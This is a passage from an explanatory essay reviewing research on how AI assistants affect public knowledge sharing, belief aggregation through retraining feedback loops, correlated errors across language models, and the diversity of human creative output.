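The number had already fallen by almost half before ChatGPT. Many users blame that decline on the site, which was quick to close questions and often unfriendly to beginners. In the next four years, the number fell by another 99 per cent. Meanwhile, the share of surveyed developers who use AI tools rose from 44 per cent in 2023 to 79 per cent in 2025, according to Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026).

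*Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compares Stack Overflow with four similar sites to separate the effect of ChatGPT from the earlier decline. Two served Russian and Chinese programmers, who had trouble getting access to ChatGPT, and two were about mathematics, which ChatGPT was then bad at. Within six months, questions and answers on Stack Overflow had fallen by 25 per cent relative to those sites. Votes on the posts hardly changed, so the lost posts were not only bad ones. *Can ChatGPT Kill User-Generated Q&A Platforms?* estimates a similar fall in questions, 28 per cent by May 2023.

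Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, question such estimates. They compared 26 Reddit advice communities, on subjects such as law and personal finance, with 90 hobby communities over the same months. Posts in the advice communities rose by about 5 per cent relative to the hobby communities, and the data rule out a fall of more than 3.4 per cent. They repeated the analysis for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed and often found "effects" as large as the published ones, because posting trends in different kinds of community were already diverging. They argue that the Stack Overflow comparison has a related weakness, since anything else that affected only that site would also be counted as an effect of ChatGPT.

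This is a good reason to distrust the exact figure of 25 per cent, but a much weaker reason to doubt that AI emptied Stack Overflow, because ordinary drift of that size can't explain a fall from 109,120 questions to 969. The Reddit result does show that people don't abandon every public forum. In *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024) also found no decline in Reddit's programming communities, and suggest that social ties protected them.

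Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, found that three years after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow questions across 30 programming languages were about 80 per cent below their earlier trend. Easy questions on well-documented topics declined most. Among questions about Python, the share of basic ones fell from about a third to 7 per cent, while the share of advanced ones rose from 15 to 54 per cent. Losing the easy questions may matter little for general knowledge, since many of them probably had answers somewhere already.

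The number of advanced questions appears to have fallen even though their share rose. If 100 questions once included 15 advanced ones, and 20 questions now include 11, the number of advanced questions has fallen by more than a quarter. This estimate is rough because the 80 per cent fall in questions covers all 30 languages. Python's decline was relatively large, so its loss of advanced questions may be greater.

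The evidence fits one step of the model, in which people who get private answers contribute less to a public stock, but it provides little information about the other steps. Programmers may be working just as hard and recording what they learn in company wikis or private chats, as Kallel and El Louadi point out. Old answers also remain online. Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026) reports a reply from a Stack Overflow executive, who said that those predicting the site's demise mistake a change in how people get knowledge for the loss of knowledge. That is fair for existing knowledge, but the model is about replacing knowledge that goes out of date, and an answer from 2015 doesn't help with software released last month.

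### Does AI add to general knowledge?

Kallel and El Louadi argue that the model's most vulnerable assumption is that AI adds nothing to general knowledge. Their main counterexample is AlphaFold, an AI system whose predictions of protein structures are available to every biologist. AI could also help people share more of what they find, for instance by turning a doctor's notes on a difficult case into a publishable report.

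Acemoglu and colleagues anticipated both points. In one extension of their model, more accurate AI also pools people's findings better, as if the community grew exponentially with τ. If that growth rate is below 1/(2(α − 1)), general knowledge still falls towards zero as accuracy increases. When α is 2, this holds if each extra unit of τ multiplies the community's effective size by less than about 1.65.

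In another extension, AI also makes discoveries, which add a fixed amount to general knowledge every period. Total collapse is then impossible, because some knowledge is added even if people do nothing. But for any given amount of AI discovery, more accurate advice still reduces both people's effort and general knowledge.

That reply holds AI discovery constant while the advice improves, but the same advances drive both. During 2026, AI systems solved several famous open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science, and anyone can build on their proofs once they are public. The assumption that AI adds little is now wrong for mathematics. In the worked example, people contribute 1 unit of precision per period without AI and 0.13 when τ first rises to 3, so AI would have to supply the other 0.87 to offset the lost effort and keep X at 4. If it supplied more, people would have both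 better advice and more general knowledge than before.

According to the paper, AI is likely to create real knowledge where a computer can check the results, as with formal proofs, and much less where checking is slow or expensive. A computer can check a proof in minutes, but nobody can find out that quickly whether a drug has a rare side effect or how a new tax rule works in practice. In such areas, people's own experience probably remains the main source of general knowledge for now.

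However, even AI answers that are easy to check add to general knowledge only if someone publishes them or developers feed them back into later models. In programming, for example, an AI agent that finds the cause of a strange bug usually tells only one user. If a thousand people have the same problem, a thousand agents may solve it separately.

### How much people differ, and how much they cut back

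Knowledge collapses completely only if people's effort responds strongly to incentives, and nobody has measured how strongly it does. None of the trials described earlier recorded how people's effort changes as an assistant they know well becomes more accurate. Kallel and El Louadi propose studying firms that introduce AI assistants at different times, but they note that this would measure how much people share in public, which isn't quite the same as how hard they work.

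They also expect large differences between occupations. Doctors and engineers have licences, reputations and legal duties to think about, so they won't stop learning just because a machine gives good answers. Acemoglu and colleagues agree that compulsory medical training makes effort less responsive and total collapse less likely, but in their model accurate advice still reduces general knowledge.

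People might also use the time they save to work on harder problems and share the results. Kallel and El Louadi think this would undermine the model if it happened on a large enough scale. The share of Stack Overflow questions that are advanced has grown, which looks like a slight sign of this, but the number of advanced questions seems to have fallen.

A third extension loosens the link between the two kinds of learning by letting general findings grow with e^β rather than in direct proportion to effort, e. When β is below 1, even a little effort produces a good deal of general knowledge. The main results hold for any β above zero, but total collapse is stable only if α − 1 is below β/4. With β at 0.4, people's effort would have to be more than twice as responsive as the original model requires before general knowledge could vanish.

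In *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, Robbins objects that everyone in the model is the same. Real communities include experienced people whose main work is to preserve knowledge and pass it on. She compares them to grandmothers, who in many societies spend decades after their childbearing years helping younger relatives. Such people don't work for the private benefit that AI advice replaces, so they would keep contributing when others stop.

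Robbins points out that the paper already contains the mathematics for this. A steady contribution from experts, like one from AI, prevents general knowledge from falling to zero. But it doesn't guarantee that general knowledge stays high, because everyone else still cuts back as the advice improves. A few experts might keep X at 0.5 in a community where it used to be 4.

Experts may also stop contributing in public. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes a University of Auckland study of 24,304 Stack Overflow contributors over 17 months, in which users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues had found similar declines among beginners and experts in the first six months. Some experts may have left because there were fewer questions to answer, or because the remaining ones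 no longer interested them. Whatever the reason, Robbins's argument depends on experts continuing to contribute where others can see.

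## One global AI or several local ones: a model of learning in networks

The knowledge-collapse model takes the accuracy of AI advice as given. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu and colleagues study what determines that accuracy when developers train an AI on people's beliefs and people adjust their beliefs to its output. Developers then retrain the AI on these adjusted beliefs, which already reflect its earlier answers. The outcome depends on whose beliefs the developers use, how quickly they retrain, and whether a single system covers every topic.

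The model measures only how accurate people's beliefs are. It does not represent their reasoning skill, so it can't show whether a shared AI makes anyone worse at thinking.

### A population that learns by averaging

Each person starts with an estimate of an unknown number, based on their own evidence. In every round, they replace it with a weighted average of their neighbours' latest estimates, usually including their own. The statistician Morris DeGroot proposed this rule in 1974. In symbols, p(t + 1) = Tp(t), where p(t) lists everyone's estimates in round t and T contains the weights they give one another. According to the survey *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (2021), everyone eventually holds the same belief under mild conditions.

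People who average like this can count the same evidence twice, as Ana might have done when Ben and Chloe gave her the same answer. An ideal reasoner would correct for the overlap, but *Networks* (2016), another survey, reports that people's behaviour in field experiments looks more like simple averaging.

A large population can still reach the truth this way, because independent errors cancel out. Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, proved that this happens only if the most influential person's share of the final answer shrinks towards zero as the population grows.

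Acemoglu and colleagues add an AI whose output in round t is a(t). Two equations then describe how everything changes:

a(t + 1) = ρa(t) + (1 − ρ)αp(t)

p(t + 1) = (1 − β)Tp(t) + βa(t)

- The training weights, α, set how much each person's belief counts in the AI's training data. They add up to 1, so αp(t) is a weighted average of people's beliefs.
- Reliance, β, is the weight a person gives to the AI's output, between 0 and 1. The rest goes to their neighbours. Reliance can differ from person to person.
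- The updating speed depends on ρ, the share of the AI's previous output that carries over into the next round. A low ρ means fast retraining.
- The learning gap is the distance between the belief everyone ends up with and the best estimate anyone could make from all the original evidence. If everyone's evidence is equally good, that best estimate is the plain average of the first estimates.

### Three people and an AI with uneven weights

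Suppose three people hold estimates of 0, 3 and 6, and each gives all three estimates equal weight. After one round of conversation they all believe 3, the correct average, so the learning gap is zero.

Now suppose developers also train an AI on the three original estimates, with weights of 1/6, 1/6 and 2/3. Its first output is 0 × 1/6 + 3 × 1/6 + 6 × 2/3 = 4.5. With a reliance of 0.5, each person moves halfway from the group's 3 to the AI's 4.5, which is 3.75. With ρ at 0.5, retraining moves the AI halfway from 4.5 to the group's 3, which is also 3.75. The people and the AI now all have the same estimate, so nothing changes after that, and the learning gap is 0.75.

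The person who started at 6 now supplies half of the final answer instead of a third. In a larger population where everyone is in contact with everyone, a person with a tenth of the training weight supplies about 5 per cent of the final answer, whether the population is a village or a whole country. This breaks Golub and Jackson's condition, so a larger population no longer guarantees a better answer.

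The harm here comes from the uneven weights, and summarising people's views need not be harmful in itself. Jayles, Sire and Kurvers (2021), in *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence*, found that people's estimates improved about as much when they saw an average of others' estimates as when they saw all of them. In experiments described in *On the graph theory of majority illusions*, people exchanged estimates in networks where everyone had the same number of contacts, and both the individual estimates and the group's average became more accurate.

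Slower retraining makes the outcome worse in this example, so the example doesn't show the paper's result about speed. With ρ at 0.9 the three people would settle on 4.25, and with ρ at 0.1 on about 3.54. They had already found the correct average by talking, so retraining on their beliefs corrects the AI. Fast retraining becomes a problem when conversation itself leads people to a wrong answer.

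### Why fast retraining is risky

Conversation can do this when a population has two partly separate groups. Suppose one has 200 members and the other 100, and two people are five times as likely to be in contact if they are in the same group. Members of the larger group then have more contacts (say 110 each, against 70), so their estimates enter more people's averages. The larger group's evidence ends up with 76 per cent of the influence, when it should have only 67 per cent, the group's share of the population.

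Developers could offset this by giving the smaller group more weight in the training data, but the right amount depends on who uses the AI. People who rely on it heavily pay less attention to one another, so their group's evidence continues to influence beliefs mainly through the training data. If only one group uses the AI, the data must therefore contain plenty of that group's beliefs, whether it is the smaller or the larger one.

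| Share of old output kept each round (ρ) | Weight on the larger group if only the smaller group uses the AI | Weight on the larger group if only the larger group uses the AI | Weights that help in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Below 54% | Above 61% | None |
| 0.9 | Below 69% | Above 58% | 58% to 69% |
| 0.99 | Below 75% | Above 58% | 58% to 75% |

(Calculated from the paper's formulas for these two groups. The limits are those for an AI that improves on conversation alone, and the larger group is assumed to follow the AI almost entirely when it uses it.)

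With fast retraining, no fixed weights work in both cases. The AI's first version is trained on the estimates people made before talking to each other. With slow retraining, people keep receiving a summary of those estimates. Fast retraining soon replaces it with a summary of beliefs that the divided network and the AI's earlier output have already shaped, so people receive their own distortions back as if they were new information.

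Acemoglu and colleagues prove that some range of training weights improves learning in all the environments they consider if ρ is above a threshold, but no range does if it is below. These environments differ in how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the AI. Under their conditions, the threshold is at least 0.5 and can be much higher. If people in the example could be anywhere from 5 to 41 times as likely to have contacts in their own group, the threshold would be about 0.98. Such a range would then exist only if almost none of the AI's output changed from one round of conversation to the next.

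The problem arises partly because developers normally have to choose weights without knowing exactly how separate the groups are and how much each relies on the AI. The theorem applies to this case. If developers did know both, some range of weights would help at any speed.

Giving the smaller group more weight in training, though meant as a correction, can widen the learning gap. Suppose both groups have a reliance of 0.1, ρ is 0.5, and developers put 40 per cent of the training weight on the larger group. On a scale where the groups' original average estimates are 0 and 1, the AI narrows the gap from 0.09 to 0.01 when contacts within a group are five times as likely as contacts between groups. But it widens the gap from 0 to 0.04 when the groups mix freely, and from 0.13 to 0.14 when contacts within a group are 41 times as likely. If developers instead put more than 80 per cent of the weight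 on the larger group, the AI makes learning worse however separate the groups are.

### Local AIs that specialise by topic

The paper also compares one global AI with several local ones. Suppose the larger group has first-hand evidence about jobs and the smaller group has first-hand evidence about hospitals. On each topic, the informed group's evidence points to 1, while the other group knows nothing and starts at 0. People average these beliefs regardless of who is informed, so without an AI the population settles on 0.76 for jobs and 0.24 for hospitals.

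Developers could instead build a separate AI for each topic and train it only on the beliefs of the group informed about that topic. Everyone can use both AIs, but each group relies more on the one for its own topic.

| | Learning gap on jobs | Learning gap on hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Two local AIs | 0.08 | 0.28 |
| One global AI | 0.31 | 0.69 |

(Calculated from the paper's equations with ρ at 0.5. Reliance on a local AI is 0.5 in the informed group and 0.2 in the other. Reliance on the global AI is 0.5 for everyone, and two thirds of its training weight is on the larger group.)

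Acemoglu and colleagues prove that local AIs narrow the gap on both topics in every environment they study, and that replacing them with a global AI widens the gap on at least one topic. The global AI has the same training weights for both topics, so the larger group has the same share of influence, s, over both final beliefs. The gap is 1 − s on jobs and s on hospitals, so the two gaps always add up to 1. They also add up to 1 without any AI. Local AIs narrow both gaps, which brings the total below 1, so a global AI must leave at least one gap wider than local AIs do.

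The theorem depends mostly on the requirement that the global AI use the same weights for every topic. A single large system need not have this limitation. If developers gave more weight to hospital staff on questions about hospitals and to employers and workers on questions about jobs, one system could do the job of both local ones. The theorem is therefore a stronger argument against mixing informed and uninformed beliefs in the same proportions on every topic than against having one provider.

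The assumption that uninformed people start at 0 also favours the local AIs. People who know nothing about a hospital often say nothing about it, so the available text may already come mostly from people who know something. The proof also requires informed people to rely more on the AI for their own topic than outsiders do. That may not hold if experts ignore the AI because they already know the subject, while outsiders depend on it.

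### What changes when evidence keeps arriving

Slow retraining looks good in this model partly because all the evidence arrives at the start and never goes out of date, so the earliest training data are the best. Collins and colleagues simulated a changing world, in which an AI that learned from people too rarely gave outdated answers.

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) found that a feedback loop can trap people in a false belief even when new evidence keeps arriving. In each round of their model, everyone takes a new measurement of an unknown number and consults an AI that combines everybody's beliefs. People treat the AI's answer as independent evidence, although it already includes their own earlier beliefs. Counting those beliefs twice makes them too confident, and the AI's next answer reflects that confidence.

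With N − 1 people and one AI, the outcome depends on

(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂

where λ₁ is how much the AI's answer reflects each person's stated belief and λ₂ is how much people trust the AI. Each trip from people to the AI and back multiplies the recycled confidence by this amount. If it is above 1, recycled confidence grows exponentially while new measurements add only a fixed amount per round, so the errors of the first few rounds are never corrected. If it is 1 or less, the population finds the truth. With 100 people, values of just over 0.1 for both λ₁ and λ₂ are enough to cause lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people may give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so large populations don't automatically cross the line.

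They also looked for signs of such a loop in about 840,000 conversations with ChatGPT over a year. They measured how varied the concepts were in users' messages about morality, politics and religion. On all three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, the trend in variety turned downwards. But over the whole period, variety fell among people using GPT-4 and rose among those using GPT-3.5. When the researchers followed individual heavy users, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after new versions, but only two were statistically significant.

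Qiu and colleagues call this early evidence and say they don't know why the drops occurred. A new version can differ from the old one in many ways unrelated to training on users' beliefs. Less varied messages also aren't necessarily less accurate, so the logs don't test either model's predictions about truth.

### Personalised AIs keep variety, but that is a different benefit

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, everyone ends up agreeing, with or without an AI, because nothing pulls people back to their original estimates. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen, 2026) uses almost the same retraining equation for writing style, but the writers in its model have lasting preferences of their own. If each writer gives the AI's style half the weight, the differences between writers are half what they would otherwise be. Retraining the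 AI on their writing changes the common style they move towards but not how much they differ.

Authors keep more of their differences if each has a personalised AI. If two thirds of the new training data come from an author's own writing and the rest from everyone's, three quarters of the differences remain. This might be a good reason to personalise writing assistants, because variety in writing is valuable in itself.

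A personalised AI, however, differs from a local aggregator. A local aggregator for hospitals pools the evidence of everyone with first-hand experience of them, whereas an AI trained mostly on one woman's beliefs about hospitals can tell her little she doesn't already think. Qiu and colleagues warn that personalisation may only replace one large echo chamber with many small ones.

### Why several general-purpose assistants may act like one

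Today's best-known assistants answer questions on almost everything, and their developers train them on similar data, so having several of them means having several global AIs, not several local ones. Acemoglu and colleagues leave the case of several global AIs to future research, but their equations cover a simple version of it.

Suppose three assistants retrain at the same speed, and everyone relies on them in the same proportions. The mix of answers people receive then follows the same equation as the output of a single AI whose training weights are the average of the three. If the three companies use nearly the same weights, the average hardly differs from any one of them, so people gain almost nothing by consulting all three.

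People do gain from having several assistants if the assistants are biased in different directions. In the example with estimates of 0, 3 and 6, a second AI with weights of 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 would first output 1.5. People who relied equally on both AIs would receive an average of 3 and stay at the correct answer. The gain comes from opposite biases, so adding a third or fourth assistant with the same bias as the first would bring the error back. Researchers have to measure how much real assistants' errors overlap.

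A local AI, in the paper's sense, differs from a global one in where its evidence comes from. Acemoglu and colleagues mention newspapers, professional bodies and local associations as earlier examples of local sources, and AI models trained mainly on one community's information as newer ones. A system that a hospital trains on its staff's records of which treatments worked would come close. A general-purpose assistant with a legal-sounding name and instructions to answer like a lawyer would not, because its training data would be unchanged.

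It is also unclear whether real assistants retrain quickly or slowly in the model's terms, where one round is one exchange of views. People talk every day, while developers usually take months to release a new AI model, which suggests slow retraining. But assistants that search the web can repeat something people posted the same morning, so the feedback loop could be fast even if a company rarely retrains its AI model.

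Specialised systems also depend on people continuing to collect first-hand evidence. The hospital's staff might collect less of it as the advice improved, like the people in the knowledge-collapse model.

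## Whether using several AI assistants keeps people's answers independent

Having several AI assistants available protects people from making the same mistake only if people consult different assistants and those assistants make mistakes on different questions.

### How people divide their use

ChatGPT's lead depends on whether one counts people or visits. The analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that ChatGPT had 46.4 per cent of monthly users at the end of May 2026, Google's Gemini 27.7 per cent and Anthropic's Claude 10.3 per cent, according to the Chinese news report *数据机构：ChatGPT全球市场份额首次跌破50%* (凤凰网, 2026). No other assistant reached 5 per cent. ChatGPT's share had never before been below half (Hale, 2026, *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time*).

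Visits are far more concentrated. EconoTimes' *Graphite Estimates ChatGPT Holds More Than 81% of Sessions* (2026) reports an estimate that ChatGPT had 61 billion of the 76 billion web and app sessions across six chatbots in September 2026. Both estimates can be right, because someone who opens ChatGPT ten times a day and Gemini once a month counts as one user of each. International Business Times' *ChatGPT vs Gemini vs Grok vs Claude* (2026) also describes Gemini and Claude as gaining quickly, but says the available measures are hard to compare.

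Visits probably matter more than users for shared mistakes, because they are closer to the number of answers people receive. If Graphite's estimate is right, the chance that two randomly chosen sessions are both with ChatGPT is about 66 per cent (0.81 × 0.81). If people divided their questions in proportion to Sensor Tower's user shares, two random questions would go to the same assistant about 30 per cent of the time.

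The number of brands also overstates how much choice people have, since a company can sell an assistant under its own name that runs on another company's model. There seems to be no reliable public count of how many products share the same few models. Outsiders can sometimes guess that two products share a model by comparing their answers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared a model from Google with one from a company called Writer. Both got about 3,100 of the same test questions wrong, and their wrong answers differed on only about four of them. The researchers knew of no public statement linking the two models.

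### How often different models make the same mistake

That pair was extreme, but Kim and colleagues found a good deal of overlap almost everywhere. They compared 71 models' published answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with one right option and three wrong ones. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options. In a second collection, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent for random choice.

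Models from the same company were more alike than models from different companies. More accurate models also agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when their companies and designs differed. Switching between two leading assistants may therefore give people less independence than switching between two weaker ones.

However, random choice is an easy standard to beat, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. People share errors for this reason too, as on the bat-and-ball puzzle. Some answer keys also contain mistakes, and two strong models that both give the true answer on those questions are counted as sharing an error. Strong models make few other errors, so these questions could explain part of their greater agreement.

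More recent tests show similar overlap. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that failed a legal question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3 per cent, less than the best single model's 90.5 per cent. When the vote was wrong, a minority of the models usually had the right answer.

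*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares three models' forecasts on 568 questions. The correlation between their errors ranged from 0.74 for Claude and Gemini to 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The paper gives a much lower typical range for people, 0.1 to 0.3, but that range comes from other research. A fair comparison would need people and models to answer the same questions, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction.

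Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to test the effects of such overlap. Twenty firms each ranked the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If firms ranked people at random, about one applicant in 300 would get no interview. When each firm picked a language model at random to do the ranking, about one in five got none. Some of this agreement is reasonable, because firms that all judged perfectly would also turn down the same people. But applicants whom the models wrongly rank low have fewer chances of finding a firm that ranks them higher.

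### How many independent sources several assistants are worth

A standard formula from survey statistics converts correlated sources into an equivalent number of independent ones. Suppose n assistants give estimates whose errors all have the same variance, σ², and any two errors have correlation r. The error of their average then has variance

σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

The average of m independent estimates has an error variance of σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent sources:

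m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Five assistants with an error correlation (r) of 0.6 are equivalent to 5 / (1 + 4 × 0.6), or about 1.5, independent assistants. Adding more assistants never raises this number above 1/r, which is about 1.7 here.

| Error correlation (r) | 3 assistants | 5 assistants | 30 assistants | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 5 | 30 | None |
| 0.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 | 4.4 | 5 |
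| 0.6 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

(The 60 per cent agreement on wrong answers that Kim and colleagues found is a different measure and can't go into this formula as r.)

Researchers have applied the formula to several kinds of task. In *Detecting Cryptographically Relevant Software Packages with Collaborative LLMs* (2026), five models sorted software packages. The correlation between them was about 0.52, which made them equivalent to 1.6 independent models. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), models made rough numerical estimates. The correlation between different models was 0.59, and 30 answers were equivalent to 1.65 independent answers. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged how short statements relate to one another. Their correlation was lower, at 0.39, but they were still equivalent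 to only 2.2 independent models. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) reports that 32 models on similar tasks supplied about two independent votes when the aim was to identify the right answer, and 2.3 to 3.75 when the aim was to match how often people gave each answer.

The formula can overstate the value of using several assistants. It treats them as equally accurate, and it measures only how much averaging reduces scattered errors. If every assistant overestimates the cost of a house repair by a fifth, the average of a hundred assistants' estimates will also be a fifth too high.

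A second assistant is less likely to reveal a mistake if it tends to get the same questions wrong as the first. Suppose two assistants each get 10 per cent of yes-or-no questions wrong, and their errors have a correlation of 0.6. When one is wrong, the other is also wrong 64 per cent of the time (0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9), so asking both exposes only about a third of the first assistant's mistakes. When they agree, there is still a 7 per cent chance that they are wrong, compared with 10 per cent for one assistant alone and about 1 per cent for two that agree and whose errors are independent.

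A user who knows which assistant is most accurate may do better by asking only that one. The best of the nine models beat the panel's majority answer by 6.5 and 2.5 percentage points on two sets of questions and trailed it by 0.2 on a third. But if everyone does this, they all depend on the same assistant again.

### People take dependent sources at face value

People could allow for this overlap by giving less weight to assistants that agree. In *Naïve information aggregation in human social learning*, Fränken, Valentin and colleagues (2024) tested whether people make this adjustment when learning from other people. Participants imagined they had landed on one of two planets. On Planet Blue, two thirds of the fish were blue and the rest red, and on Planet Red it was the other way round. Over ten rounds, each participant caught an occasional fish, saw the latest guesses of two other players,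 B and C, and guessed which planet they were on.

In the first experiment, B and C were simulated and always made the same guesses. The researchers told one group of 50 people that C could see B's guesses. Anyone who allowed for this should have ended up favouring Planet Red, because C would have needed strong evidence of red fish to disagree with B. Only 34 per cent of the group favoured it. Across the whole experiment, 48 per cent of participants best fitted a model of someone who takes every guess at face value and tends to stick to earlier answers. Another 24 per cent best fitted a model that differed only in correcting for who saw whose guesses.

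The second experiment used three real people per group, and a diagram on the screen showed throughout who could see whom. In the 21 groups where C could see B, the face-value model best described 13 of the 21 people who had to weigh both players' guesses (62 per cent), and the correcting model best described two (10 per cent).

People who use two AI assistants get no such diagram. The assistants have different names and designs, and users can't see how much training data the companies share. Nobody in these experiments consulted an AI, but if most people ignore a dependence researchers drew for them, they will probably also ignore a hidden one. Someone who gets the same answer from ChatGPT and Gemini is then likely to feel almost twice as well supported, even though the second answer added very little.

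### Similar replies when there is no right answer

When people ask for a slogan or a story idea, the concern is more that everyone will get the same suggestion than that the suggestion will be wrong. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests of this kind and collected 50 replies to each request from each model. They used software to convert each reply into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then calculated how similar the lists were, with 1 for identical replies.

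Average similarity between replies from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Repeated replies from a single model averaged above 0.8 on 79 per cent of the requests, so switching models often produced little more variety than asking the same model again. Some replies overlapped word for word, as when models from DeepSeek and OpenAI both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" when asked to describe a collection of iPhone cases.

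A similarity score of 0.8 between two replies is hard to interpret. Jiang and colleagues mention that replies to unrelated requests score between 0.1 and 0.2, but any two replies to the same request share a topic and usually a format. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, found that replies to the same request scored about 0.7 even when they expressed clearly different ideas. Between 20 and 32 per cent of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61 per cent of the pairs in Jiang and colleagues' study. The models seem to converge on the same ideas, but much less than the comparison with unrelated requests suggests.

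Schaeffer and colleagues also examined the ideas in replies to the original study's best-known prompt, which asked for a metaphor about time. The original replies seemed to form two clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". They had an AI model label what each reply compared time to. In 2,150 of the original replies, from 43 models, 90 per cent used a river and only about 3 per cent used weaving. In 750 new replies from 15 models, 80.5 per cent used a river. This is evidence against the two-cluster description, as they argue, but it also means that someone who switches assistants is less likely to get a different idea than if there were two common metaphors.

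Time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried, and people have been comparing it to a river since antiquity. Neither team measured how varied people's own answers would be. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to in a small pilot, but suspected that most of the "human" answers they bought online came from AI. Kim and colleagues cite a study by Wenger and Kenett that compared models with people on creative tasks and found the models' responses much more similar to each other than people's were.

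Rewording a request can help even with a single assistant. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to answer as a poet known for startling imagery, the share of classifiable replies that used the most common idea fell from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not reliably increase. He and colleagues had seen a much larger effect from adding one sentence in their grid game.

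Longer tasks may leave more room for differences. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, reused a project in which 73 research teams had used the same data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. They ran two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each on the same task. Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams did. Claude Code tried an average of 53 versions of the analysis per run, nearly three times as many as Codex. Codex almost always used one standard type of statistical model, while Claude Code regularly used two.

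A research team that ran both agents would therefore see more ways of analysing the data than a team that ran only one. But the agents shared some habits. On the one outcome that combined several survey questions into a single scale, both agents' estimates differed from the human teams' in the same direction.

### Variety among people who use AI

People can change an assistant's suggestions before using them, so similar replies need not lead to equally similar work. In the best-known early result, from Doshi and Hauser in 2024, writers who received ideas from a language model wrote better stories, but their stories were more alike.

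Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks*, studied what happens as more people use the same AI. Their 2,250 participants wrote very short stories or proposed explanations for odd events, such as stars disappearing one by one from the sky. Some worked alone, while others shared the work with an AI in different ways. The researchers then mixed answers from these groups to simulate populations in which different shares of people use the AI.

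They measured variety as the average difference between two randomly chosen answers. Both answers may come from people working alone, both from AI users, or one from each, which gives

V(x) = (1 − x)²V₀ + 2x(1 − x)V₀₁ + x²V₁

Here V₀ is the average difference between two unaided answers, V₁ between two AI-assisted ones, and V₀₁ between one of each. Suppose V₀ and V₀₁ are both 1 and V₁ is 0.6. Variety falls from 1 to 0.9 if half the population uses the AI, and to 0.6 if everyone does. A society could therefore notice little change while adoption is low and lose variety quickly later. If AI-assisted answers are nearly as varied as unaided ones but differ from them (for example, V₁ is 0.9 and V₀₁ is 1.1), variety rises slightly and then falls as adoption grows. Several of the measured curves had this shape.

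With a single model, variety generally fell as adoption grew, and it fell fastest when people copied the AI's answer. In a follow-up, the researchers offered each kind of help from GPT-5.4 to about 50 people, who could accept or decline it.

| What the AI did | Share who accepted | Variety | Quality | Time spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the whole answer | 50% | 0.84 | 1.24 | 0.60 |
| Wrote a draft for people to finish | 53% | 0.94 | 1.03 | 0.79 |
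| Suggested ideas for people to write up | 67% | 1.05 | 0.95 | 0.88 |

(A value of 1 is the result when everyone works alone. The figures cover everyone who was offered the help, including those who declined it.)

The option that reduced variety most also earned people the best ratings in the least time, so individuals have good reason to choose it. Each person who does makes the overall set of answers only slightly more alike, and nobody notices their own effect.

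Nguyen and colleagues also tested an AI that drew at random on five models from different companies. In most arrangements, people who worked with it produced more varied answers than people who worked with the single model. But the researchers also had this AI answer in the voice of randomly chosen characters, or "personas", so the added variety could have come from the models, the personas or both. A single company could supply the personas without using its competitors' models.

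In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate or sustain*, Dong and Yakura (2026) had 644 people write metaphors about experiences such as a boring class or a disgusting meal. One group worked alone. Another received five complete metaphors from GPT-4o that they could adopt, change or ignore. A third wrote their own metaphors and got help only with the short explanation that went with each.

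The writers who received metaphors produced the metaphors most similar to one another. Their average similarity was 0.036 higher than the 0.42 for native speakers working alone, on a scale where 1 means every metaphor is identical. The writers who got help only with explanations showed no measurable loss of variety in their metaphors, but when the researchers analysed metaphors and explanations together, that group's work had also become more alike.

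This last result helps explain why the two studies differ. In the experiments by Nguyen and colleagues, variety mostly remained when the AI suggested ideas and people wrote the answer, while in this study AI ideas reduced it. But a metaphor is only a few words long, so a person who accepts the AI's idea has accepted nearly the whole answer. In both studies, variety fell most in text the AI had largely written.

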